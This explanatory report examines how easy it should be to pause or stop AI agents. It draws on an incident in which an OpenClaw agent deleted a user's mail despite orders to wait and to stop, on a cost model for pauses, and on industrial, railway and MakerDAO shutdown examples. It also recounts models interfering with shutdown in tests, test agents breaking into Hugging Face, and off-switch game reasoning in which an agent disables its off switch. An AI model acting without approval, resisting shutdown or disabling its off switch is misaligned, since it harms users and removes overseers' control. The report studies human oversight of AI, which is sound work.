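# How cheap should it be for a human to pause an autonomous AI system?

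## What pausing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop so that it can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Pausing an agent means halting it while keeping its state, so that the work can resume. Agents act quickly and sometimes wrongly, so a person who sees one going wrong has to halt it before it does much harm. The system's designers have to decide how hard pausing should be. Requiring a form, a password and a second signature will let harmful runs continue while someone completes those steps, but if anyone can pause an agent with a tap, people will halt useful work by mistake, and a few will do so deliberately.

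### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent released the previous November. Yue directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful when it has full access to the user's inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and sent it messages from her phone.

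According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was already archiving old mail from some of the director's accounts when she gave it another inbox to check. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting anyway.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a written description of her screenshot, which gives the timing. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". Commands kept appearing between her messages. One carried the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of mail to keep, and another was meant to loop until everything old was gone. Yue gave up on the phone, ran to the Mac mini "like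 I was defusing a bomb", and ended the processes by hand.

Accounts differ on what she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the agent attempted to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that it deleted hundreds, in a summary labelled "AI generated". In a later message to the agent, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue wrote that "you were deleting my emails without my approval" and that it had not stopped until she killed all the processes on the host. Her message shows that mail was removed, but not how much. The commands in the screenshot were to move mail to the trash, where it can usually be recovered for a while, so "deleted" may overstate the permanent loss.

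### Model, program, tools and credentials

The agent's structure helps explain why three orders to stop had no effect. The model produces only text. To send an email, it writes a request, and a conventional piece of software, the program, carries it out using credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open the mail account, the calendar and so on. The program then adds the result to the running record of the conversation and passes the record back to the model, which produces the next request. This loop continues until the model stops producing requests or something interrupts it.

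The record has a size limit, which engineers call the context window. Everything in the record counts toward that limit, including the user's instructions and the text of every email the agent opens. When the record fills up, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue had tried the same instruction on a small practice inbox, and it had worked well. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval, which she had relied on as a safeguard.

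Her stop messages had a different problem. OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, as commenters pointed out. But before *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that her post seems to have prompted, the program recognised only "/stop" and six bare words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The match had to be exact, apart from capitals and stray spaces, so the program treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as an ordinary message, though "Stop" alone would have ended the run.

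Ordinary messages could wait a long time. In *streaming and queue mode*, one user complained that OpenClaw by default held any message that arrived mid-run until the run had finished. If Yue's copy had the same list and the same default, the model may not have received her orders while it was deleting her mail. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the one in much of the coverage, that the agent defied her.

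An in-band stop is a request sent through the channel the agent reads, and it works only if the agent complies. An out-of-band stop acts on the program, the credentials or the server, and needs no cooperation from the agent. Yue's three messages were in-band, and killing the processes was out-of-band. Typing only the word "stop" would also have been out-of-band, even on the same phone and in the same chat window, because the program would have caught it and cancelled the run without involving the model. The type of stop depends on what has to act on the message, and the screen where the user types it is a poor guide to that.

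Within two days of Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers released a test version with a much longer list of stop phrases, support for several more languages, and tolerance for trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" An earlier draft of the change included a check that "do not do that" would *not* stop the agent, but the release reversed the check so that the phrase would stop it. All three of Yue's phrases are on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. "Wait" is no longer on it, plausibly because people type it for other reasons.

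The phrase still has to be the whole message, though, so "please stop" works but "please stop deleting my mail" does not. The strictness is reasonable, since a looser rule would end a run whenever somebody asked the agent to tell a friend to stop by at six. But a frightened user who adds a few words of explanation is back to sending an in-band message.

Messages that match no stop command now go into the active run by default, which is an improvement on queuing them but does not stop the run. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a tool call already running normally finishes first, and a batch of calls launched together runs to the end. The guide warns that a natural-language request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", whereas stop commands take a separate cancellation path and report what happened. Even stop commands leave a gap, because users are advised to ask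 the agent to kill any commands it has left running in the background.

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes controlled tests in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. A pause must therefore not depend on the model's consent. The inbox case leads to the same conclusion, though it involved no resistance, only a lost instruction and an unlucky choice of words.

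### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six sites where an out-of-band stop can act, and the table follows that scheme. The "deployer" is whoever puts the agent to work, whether a company or a single user.

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves going | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends the output of new instructions | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
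| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | Stops the program | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other callers | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program runs on, with its tool calls already out | Model provider |
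| The compute hardware | Withholds the processors | Existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may suffer damage | Utility or data centre |

Yue was able to stop the program through its server because she owned the server, it was in her home, and the whole program ran on it. She could probably also have withdrawn the program's access to her mail from her phone, if she had known where the setting was, since mail providers generally let account holders do this. That would have left the agent running with nothing to delete. Stopping the model or its servers would have required help from the company that supplied the model, which she could not have got in three minutes.

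Most organisations are in a worse position than she was, because the program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI governance and found none that provides for halting an agent at several sites at once. No instrument in force covers three of the six sites (the servers a deployment runs on, the hardware and the power supply).

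The list is also incomplete. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been trading messages through a shared store of software components, which Perez considers another place where somebody could have intervened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Without control over the agents, Hugging Face could protect itself but could not stop them from doing something else.

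### Pause, shutdown, undo, withdrawal

People use "stop" for several different things, and the inbox incident mixes up at least two of them.

Unlike a shutdown, which ends the run, a pause keeps the agent's state so that work can resume. Yue's action on the Mac mini was a shutdown. OpenClaw's stop command is also a shutdown. It aborts the current run, clears the messages waiting behind it, and ends any helper agents the run started. OpenClaw also has a "Send now" link, which interrupts a running tool and gives the model the user's message while the run stays open. This is a faster way to correct the agent, not a pause, because the model then decides what to do next.

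The line between pause and shutdown can move with a software update. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, the September 2026 release, eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. That is welcome if a power cut was what interrupted the task. For someone in Yue's position it could mean that the job she killed comes back, so it matters whether a person who halts an agent means "hold on" or "never again", and whether the controls let them say which. (What state a halted agent should be left in is a subject of its own.)

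Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping: messages already sent, orders and payments already placed, and records already changed all stay as they are, whichever site the halt acts on. Ending the processes on the Mac mini did not restore any of Yue's mail, so anything she recovered came back by other means. This may be only a nuisance for an inbox with a trash folder, but a payment or an email to a customer may be impossible to reverse.

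Withdrawing a product is different again because it affects every user. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages until July 1. Such a withdrawal has little to do with one person halting one agent, though commentators use the phrase "kill switch" when they discuss it. It takes the model away from users whose agents were doing no harm. It also does not directly stop tool calls already under way, and a program that can switch to another company's model may carry on.

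### What a pause costs

The full burden of a pause consists of the effort and delay of calling it, the work it interrupts, and the blame or penalty that follows. In this report, "friction" means the effort, delay and blame that fall on the caller personally, before or after the pause. Friction excludes interrupted work, even when some of it was the caller's own, because a designer can often reduce friction without changing the value of that work.

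Stopping the agent took Yue considerable effort for such a small task. She wrote three messages, ran through her home, and then had to know which processes to kill. Typing the right four-letter word would have been enough. Much of the effort therefore came from not knowing the command. She would have had to learn it beforehand, and few people read the manual for a stop command while everything is going well. The longer list of phrases makes stopping easier because users have less to remember.

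Harm accumulates while a person is trying to stop an agent. At least two minutes passed between her first order and her last, and the run took more time. There is no reliable figure for how fast the agent was working. As a hypothetical example, an agent that trashes 20 emails with each command and issues a command every ten seconds would trash 240 emails in two minutes. The same delay would do almost no harm with an agent that drafts replies for later review, so how much delay is tolerable depends on what the agent is doing.

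The halt interrupted only a little useful work here. She had other accounts in the middle of being archived, and by her own description she killed every process on the host, including the useful ones. A bare "stop" would have been tidier, since it ends only the run in one conversation. Blunt halts tend to interrupt more unrelated work the further they are applied from the particular task, and cutting the power is the extreme case.

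Pausing an agent can also involve blame, which turned out to be the worst part for Yue. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She herself called the incident a "rookie mistake", and within about ten days a speaker was discussing it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The word "Allows" in 404 Media's headline, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, implies that she was at fault. Few headlines focused on the stop command, which accepted "STOP" but not "STOP OPENCLAW", even though OpenClaw's developers evidently thought this worth fixing at once.

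Yue's case is weak evidence about how people treat those who halt an agent. Nobody criticised her for stopping it; they criticised her for letting it loose on her real inbox, and she chose to tell the story. But when an employee halts an agent at work, the halt itself may reveal the mistake, because it leaves a log entry, an idle system and a manager asking why. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for the person at the controls who absorbs the blame without having had much control, a term Perez takes up from earlier work on automation in aviation. Even if stopping an agent only requires typing four letters, it can be a hard decision for someone who expects to take the blame.

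## How to work out the right price for a pause

An employee who expects blame for halting an agent will wait for stronger evidence than the employer would want. We can calculate that gap, and the incentive that would close it, with a simple illustrative model that uses hypothetical dollar amounts.

### The break-even point

Suppose a harmful run would do damage worth *L* if left alone, and a pause now would avert a share *s* of it. The pause costs *D* in interrupted work, whether or not the run is harmful. If the chance that the run is harmful is *p*, a pause averts *p* × *sL* of damage on average. Society as a whole gains when that exceeds *D*, that is, when *p* is above *D*/(*sL*). If *D* is $400 and *sL* is $10,000, the threshold is 4%, so it is worth pausing a run that is 95% likely to be fine.

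The person at the controls does a different sum. Let *a* be the share of the loss that falls on this person, *b* the share of the interrupted work, and *f* the friction, with effort, delay and blame all converted into dollars. A purely self-interested person pauses when

*a* × *p* × *sL* > *b* × *D* + *f*

At society's threshold *p* × *sL* equals *D*, so the left side comes to *aD*. The person's threshold falls in the same place when *aD* equals *bD* + *f*, or

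*f* = (*a* − *b*) × *D*

| Who is watching | Share of the loss (*a*) | Share of the interrupted work (*b*) | Odds of harm needed with no friction | Friction that puts the threshold at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who owns everything at stake | 1 | 1 | 4% | $0 |
| Someone fully at risk who bears none of the downtime | 1 | 0 | Anything above zero | $400 |
| An employee | 0.05 | 0.3 | 24% | −$100, a reward |
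| The same employee, if the employer ignores downtime when judging performance | 0.05 | 0 | Anything above zero | $20 |

Summer Yue was roughly in the owner's position. Both the mail and the archiving that a pause would interrupt were hers, so pausing should have taken almost no effort. Having to run to the Mac mini protected nobody from a careless stop.

The employee is the more worrying case. With no friction at all, the employee won't pause until the probability of harm reaches 24%, six times society's threshold. Paperwork and awkwardness worth $30 raise that to 30%. If friction reaches $380, the employee gains nothing by pausing even a run that is certain to do harm, and someone who fears a bad performance review could easily value the blame for pausing that highly. Paying the employee $100 for each pause would correct this. Leaving downtime out of the employee's performance figures would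 also work, but then a small amount of friction is right, perhaps a short written explanation the next day.

The formula for *f* doesn't include *p* or *L*, so the designer needs to know what a pause costs and who pays, but can leave the judgement of danger to whoever is watching. The right friction also scales with *D*. If a pause cost $40 instead of $400, the right friction would range from a $10 reward to a $40 charge, and setting it wrongly would do less damage.

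If the reward for pausing is set at the right level, an employee who halts a healthy run loses money overall, because they collect $100 and lose $120 in interrupted work. But a $20 loss is a weak deterrent, and anyone with a private reason to want the agent idle for an afternoon would accept it. People with little at stake have little reason to be careful about whether they pause, whatever the value of *f*.

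### Why most justified presses are false stops

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that an observer judges harmful and harmless runs correctly 95% of the time. In 100,000 runs, the observer pauses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 54 of those 5,090 pauses is correct, even though the observer is usually right, because harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones.

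Pressing still pays if *D* is $50 and *sL* is $10,000. The threshold is then 0.5%, and a run that has alarmed this observer has a 1.9% chance of being harmful. Over the 100,000 runs, the pauses cost $254,500 and avert $950,000 of harm. A manager who looked only at the hit rate would see 53 mistakes in every 54 presses and might reasonably think the observer was too quick to press. But disciplining the observer until the presses stopped would lose almost $700,000 in net savings.

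With *D* at $400, the same 5,090 presses cost about $2.04 million, more than twice what they save, so the observer should leave those runs alone unless better evidence becomes available. The presses break even when a pause costs about $187. The observer's skill and the danger are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the number of false stops alone whether a button is too easy to press. At a threshold of 0.5%, a press that just meets the threshold is still worth making, even though such presses will be wrong 199 times in 200.

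### Obstacles beforehand and penalties afterwards

In the formula, $20 of friction counts the same whether it comes from a password screen or a reprimand. In practice, an obstacle such as a password screen also delays the pause, which reduces *s*, the share of the harm that the pause can still avert.

Suppose the $10,000 of harm builds up evenly over ten minutes. If people must spend two minutes logging in before the button works, each true stop comes after another $2,000 of harm. Over the 95 true stops above, that adds up to $190,000. With *D* at $50, the login would have to prevent 3,800 of the 4,995 false stops to make up for that. The login delays correct and mistaken presses alike, and the delay does the most harm when the agent is working fastest.

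A penalty imposed after the pause does not change *s*. It can also be limited to false stops, whereas an obstacle has to apply to every stop because nobody knows at the moment of pressing whether the stop is false. Exempting true stops hardly changes the amount. Someone fully at risk who bears none of the downtime should face a penalty of $400 for every pause or about $417 for every false one, because 96 presses in 100 are false at the 4% threshold. If the penalty is a fine, somebody receives the money, whereas nobody gains from the minutes spent on a form. Railways apply the same idea when they leave the emergency handle within reach and fine passengers for misusing it.

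A penalty requires somebody to decide whether the stop was false, and a successful pause removes much of the evidence by preventing the harm. People who expect an unfair inquiry will treat the penalty as nearly certain, even when they are right to pause the system. An employee like the one in the table, who ought to receive $100, should not face a penalty at all. Penalties also work only when someone can identify the person and collect from them, which may not be possible when a stranger halts a public-facing agent for fun.

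### Uncertain odds, mixed motives and shared faults

The observer in these examples knows how common harmful runs are. In a real deployment that figure may be a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of harm after an alarm from the same observer is only 0.19%, and pressing loses money even at $50 a pause. If 1 run in 100 is harmful, the chance is 16%, and pressing saves money even at $400.

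The designer can calculate *f* without estimating the base rate, but the result is right only if the observer's estimate is unbiased. Someone who habitually overestimates danger threefold will press too early unless the friction is set to (3*a* − *b*) × *D*. For the person fully at risk, this raises the friction from $400 to $1,200. A new user may overestimate or underestimate the danger, so a single setting will suit some people badly.

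People in most workplaces aren't purely self-interested. Someone who values another person's dollar half as much as their own needs half the correction, so the employee's $100 reward becomes $50 and the $400 charge becomes $200. Someone who cared equally about everyone's losses would need no correction. The more people care about others' losses, the less it matters if a designer who can't measure *a* and *b* gets them wrong.

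The model also treats each run as independent. Copies of one agent often share a fault, so halting one may lead someone to check the others. If 20 copies have the same fault, one pause could avert up to 20 times as much harm, and at $400 a pause the threshold could drop from 4% to as low as 0.2%. Connections between systems can also weaken the case for pausing. If other programs are waiting for the agent's output, *D* includes their idle time, and halting a shared server interrupts harmless runs along with the suspect one.

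### When an agent gains by leaving the button alone

All of this assumes that the button still works when someone presses it. An agent that can disable its own off switch might have a reason to, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a rational agent would leave the switch enabled.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot's only objective is the human's benefit, but it is uncertain what *U* is. It can act without giving the human a say, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

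A perfectly rational human permits the action exactly when *U* is not negative. With such a human, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. If the robot acts at once, it loses the human's check against a negative *U*. Waiting can therefore be better even when the robot is very confident that its plan is good. But a robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the human, so waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Any chance that the human will decide wrongly gives that robot a reason to bypass the switch.

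Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a fallible human, who errs often when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is. Write π(*U*) for the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ for the slope of that curve, which measures how strongly the decision responds to what the action is worth. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the best alternative, is

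Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here E[π′] is the average slope, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness. The second is the expected loss from the overrides if they happened at random. The robot leaves the switch alone when the first term is larger. When the first term is smaller, the robot goes ahead without asking if it expects the action to be good, and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely, and the toddler cannot tell good driving from bad, so a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

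The same game can model the observer who is right 95% of the time, with two possible outcomes in place of the bell curve. If each pause costs $50, an agent that lets this observer stop it leaves its owner $695,500 better off over 100,000 runs than an agent that nobody can stop, but if each pause costs $400, it leaves the owner $1,086,000 worse off. At $400, an agent devoted to its owner's interests and sure of these odds would therefore disable the button unless the observer's error rate fell from 5% to below about 2.3%. Reducing the cost of the work that each pause interrupts thus gives the agent more reason to permit pauses. The effect of making the button easier to press is less clear, because it may lead to more mistaken presses as well as more correct ones.

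The theorem describes an idealised agent, and several of its conditions may fail in practice. It assumes that the robot faces a single decision and that the human's choice is its only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, use that source to learn about *U*, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states a further assumption, that the human knows what the action is worth while the robot does not. But someone watching an agent issue commands to a mail server may understand those commands less well than the model that wrote them.

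A designer also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more likely to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot's objective is to benefit the human, which is the hardest part to achieve. Some models in the tests Oren Perez describes interfered with shutdown, so the theorem can't replace an out-of-band stop.

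### MakerDAO's shutdown price

Some people gain from the pause itself. A rival seller who makes $2,000 whenever a shop's purchasing agent is idle will pause it unless doing so costs more than $2,000. An honest employee watching the same agent should instead be paid $100 to pause it, so a single price would be wrong for at least one of them.

MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, runs a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain and tried to set such a price in real money. Borrowers lock up collateral to obtain Dai, a digital coin designed to stay at one dollar, and holders of another token, MKR, vote on the rules. The Emergency Shutdown Module let a minority of those holders shut down the whole system. This went further than a pause, though the holders could have relaunched it afterwards.

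According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the module was mainly used to defeat a malicious vote or stop thieves from exploiting a critical bug. Holders supported a shutdown by depositing MKR, which they lost for good even if deposits fell short of the set threshold. Once deposits reached the threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown, and people with Dai could exchange it for a share of the collateral. The remaining MKR holders could vote to replace the lost tokens, but this wasn't guaranteed.

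In early April 2021 the threshold was 50,000 MKR. According to Tally's governance newsletter (2021), members wanted to raise it because traders could by then bet against, or hedge, almost 50,000 MKR. An attacker could short MKR by borrowing and selling it, trigger the shutdown with other MKR, and buy back the borrowed amount after the price collapsed. Maker Relay, a community newsletter, listed a vote to raise the threshold to 75,000, and its next issue recorded that the change took effect on April 26. By May 2022 the threshold was 100,000. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising it to 150,000, and the change was in force by that summer.

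A research note from mid-2022, *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, worked through the attack. At $1,500 a token, the 150,000 MKR needed to trigger a shutdown cost $225 million. The attacker could borrow at most 110,000 MKR to sell short, which would earn about $157 million if the price fell to $75. The attacker would therefore lose roughly $68 million, enough to deter anyone seeking a profit. On the same assumptions, the previous threshold of 100,000 MKR would have given the attacker a profit of almost $7 million.

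The token's price doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the cost and the gain. The attack breaks even when the threshold equals the number of tokens available to borrow times the fraction by which the price falls. That break-even threshold is 104,500 MKR if the price falls 95%, and 55,000 MKR if it falls 50%, the low end of the range that the note considered reasonable. The threshold's dollar value can therefore mislead. MKR passed $4,000 for the first time around the April 2021 vote, so 75,000 tokens cost about $300 million then, which is more than 150,000 tokens cost a year later.

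Honest MKR holders had a weak incentive to trigger a shutdown. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* pointed out that a holder who learned of a critical bug would probably do better to sell MKR than to burn it. In the model's terms, the friction was the depositor's entire stake, while much of the benefit went to borrowers, Dai holders and other MKR holders who had given up nothing. The threshold was more than 15% of all MKR, and reaching it would have taken at least ten wallets acting together. Practice drills would not have removed the incentive to sell, since nobody in a drill can sell before the bad news gets out.

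Depositing a little and hoping that others would follow was worse still. Sky warned that voters would see the deposits arriving and might disconnect the module before the total reached the threshold. Even honest voters might do this to keep trolls from shutting the system down. For a time, the stop was less reliable than its price suggested. Tally (2021) reported that the April upgrade also fixed a flaw that left the voting contract with power over the core accounts during a shutdown, so an attacker might have stolen funds before the shutdown finished.

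A high price also doesn't deter someone who isn't trying to make money. The research note said that a government-backed group, for example, might accept a $225 million loss, and suggested that members consider disabling the module. In *Forum at a Glance*, nothsa, alec and artem_gordon (2022) summarised the informal poll that followed and noted that without the module, a shutdown would have to wait out the 48-hour delay on ordinary votes.

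A proposal from Sky (2025) eventually disabled the module by setting the required amount of MKR to infinity, and the documentation now marks it as deprecated. This is weak evidence about whether priced buttons work, since the change was one item in a long list for moving votes from MKR to a new token. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit*, a review of the code for the move, treated the economic effects of turning the module off as out of scope. Sky's proposal also added a tool for cancelling approved changes during the 48-hour delay, which can stop a bad vote without shutting down the whole system.

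*A new defence against governance attacks*, a separate research note, had proposed something closer to a pause. It addressed the problem that honest holders had 48 hours to decide whether to destroy their own tokens, possibly based on confused information, and that many large holders kept their MKR with custodians and could not move it in time. Under the proposal, holders would lock up their tokens instead of destroying them. In the note's example, 50,000 locked MKR would let anyone cancel pending changes for a week, and the tokens would stay locked for a month. The other holders could vote to return the tokens early if the alarm turned out to be false but honest, or leave them locked for the full month if they concluded that the depositors had been stalling.

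This is a penalty imposed afterwards, but collecting it isn't a problem because the depositor hands over the stake in advance. It costs someone who makes an honest mistake far less than forfeiting the tokens would. It also costs obstructors little, and the note conceded that a malicious minority could use it to hold up an urgent security fix. The early refund needs a majority vote, so depositors would be asking for leniency from the majority they had just blocked.

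## What a pause does to work in progress

*D*, the cost of the interrupted work, depends on the condition in which a halt leaves things, although the break-even calculation treats it as a fixed sum. Idle time is often the smaller part of it. A halt may come after a customer has paid but before the order reaches the warehouse, or it may leave a loaded train on a slope with its brakes losing pressure. If a pause costs $400 in idle time and has a 5% chance of causing a problem that costs $20,000 to fix, its expected cost is $1,400. If pausing a harmful run would avert $10,000 of harm, the chance of harm needed to justify the pause is then 14%, compared with 4% when only idle time is counted.

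A system is in a safe state when it does no further harm and people can leave it alone. Some machines reach a safe state as soon as the power goes off. Others reach one only after a series of steps, and a few need something to keep running while they are stopped.

### Emergency stops on machines

Two international standards govern the red emergency stop button on a factory machine: ISO 13850 for the emergency stop, and IEC 60204-1 for the machine's electrical equipment. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, lists the main requirements. A single human action has to trigger the stop. The button has to work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions, without impairing other protective measures. The machine has to stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and resetting it must not restart the machine. According to Control Design,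 a trade publication, operators commonly reset the button by twisting it or pulling it out, and then give a separate command to restart.

Restarting the machine takes at least two movements, while stopping it takes only one. The extra step happens while the machine is stopped, so a minute spent checking adds only a minute of idle time, whereas a minute spent logging in before a stop leaves the machine running.

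Each button also has a span of control, which can be one section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. The standard requires that people at the button be able to tell what its span is. Summer Yue had no such indication when she killed every process on her Mac mini, including the useful ones.

IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop removes the power at once, which suits a small conveyor belt that stops almost immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing the power. A heavy roller in a printing press might need this because it would keep spinning without its motor to brake it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards, which suits a robot arm that has to keep holding a heavy part. According to iTeh Standards' summary, the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 allowed only categories 0 and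 1 for an emergency stop, presumably because a machine with live power can still move.

In ISO (2006), an emergency stop is meant to protect "work in progress" as well as people and machinery. A stop that ruins the work has therefore failed at part of its job, though the loss is sometimes worth accepting. Escalators involve the same choice. For ordinary halts, Perez describes a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their footing. The emergency button stops the steps immediately and can injure riders, so pressing it makes sense only when someone is in more danger than a fall would pose to the others.

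### Systems that are dangerous when they stop

During a reaction, a chemical plant's running equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and build it into several layers. An operator responds to alarms, and if that fails, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Relief valves and physical containment back up both. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state, so a failure of the safety equipment tends to stop the plant properly.

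That design helped expose an attack in 2017. Perez recounts that the malware, later named Triton, was built to reprogram a petrochemical plant's safety controllers and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Aviation regulators also allow for an orderly stop. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

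#### Lac-Mégantic

In 2013, a freight train stood still for about two hours before it rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and destroyed the town centre. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) reconstructs what happened to the train during those two hours.

An engineer working alone parked the train at about 10:50 p.m. on July 5, on a downhill stretch of main line at Nantes, seven miles from the town. Its 72 tank cars held about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The engineer set seven hand brakes, shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running. It fed compressed air to the locomotives' own brakes, which supplied most of the force holding the train. The engineer tested the hand brakes without first releasing the air brakes, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone.

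At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the lead locomotive. The firefighters cut its fuel, which stopped the engine and put out the fire. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed the railway's instructions. But no other locomotive was running, and air began to leak from the brakes.

| Braking force, in pounds | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
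|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead engine running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| About an hour after it stopped | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

The train began to roll at about 1 a.m. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the town about fifteen minutes later. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The leak was too slow to trigger the train's automatic brakes. Pressure fell by about 1 psi a minute, and the brakes would have come on only at about 3 psi a minute. A faster leak would probably have kept the train where it was until morning. Switching off the breakers would normally have applied the brakes too, but the railway's wiring prevented this. Two of the locomotives could have restarted themselves when the brake pressure dropped, but the engineer had shut them down, unaware of an instruction to leave them running.

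People on the scene had chances to notice the problem. The railway sent a track foreman with no background in running locomotives to meet the firefighters. The traffic controller knew no engine was running and assumed the hand brakes were sufficient. The railway did not call an engineer back, partly because of rest rules and partly because doing so would have affected the next morning's departure.

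The firefighters were right to stop a burning engine. The fault was that the parked train relied on that engine to stay in place. Investigators calculated that with no air pressure in the brakes, the train would have needed between 18 and 26 hand brakes. The danger continued after the derailment. The locomotives had broken away and come to rest in two groups on an upward slope in the eastern part of the town. The front group's hand brakes lost some of their grip as the wheels cooled, and after about 90 minutes it rolled back towards the centre and hit the other group.

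Canadian regulators responded with rules about what a railway must do after stopping a train. Perez notes that one rule forbade leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### Why a passenger alarm may not stop the train

A stationary train also endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if one was nearer. The guard laid small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Today a crew can clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied and set its signals to danger.

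In an emergency, a train needs to stop where passengers can get out. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes London Underground trains with a similar rule. If any part of the train is at a platform, the alarm applies the emergency brake. Otherwise the train automatically continues to the next station, on the principle that staff can best handle an emergency there. Passengers who climbed out in a tunnel could touch the live rail.

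At Holland Park station on August 25, 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled part of a train with thin smoke and a burning smell. A passenger pulled the alarm handle seconds after departure, which stopped the train after about five metres. The front of the first carriage was in the tunnel, and the rest of the train was at the platform with the doors locked.

The driver used the intercom to ask the passengers in one carriage what was wrong. They shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "there's a fight". About 47 seconds after the train stopped, the driver called the line controller and then left the cab to investigate. The rules required an investigation before anyone opened the doors, because the front of the train was in the tunnel. Passengers elsewhere on the train heard no announcement, and those looking out at the platform saw no staff responding.

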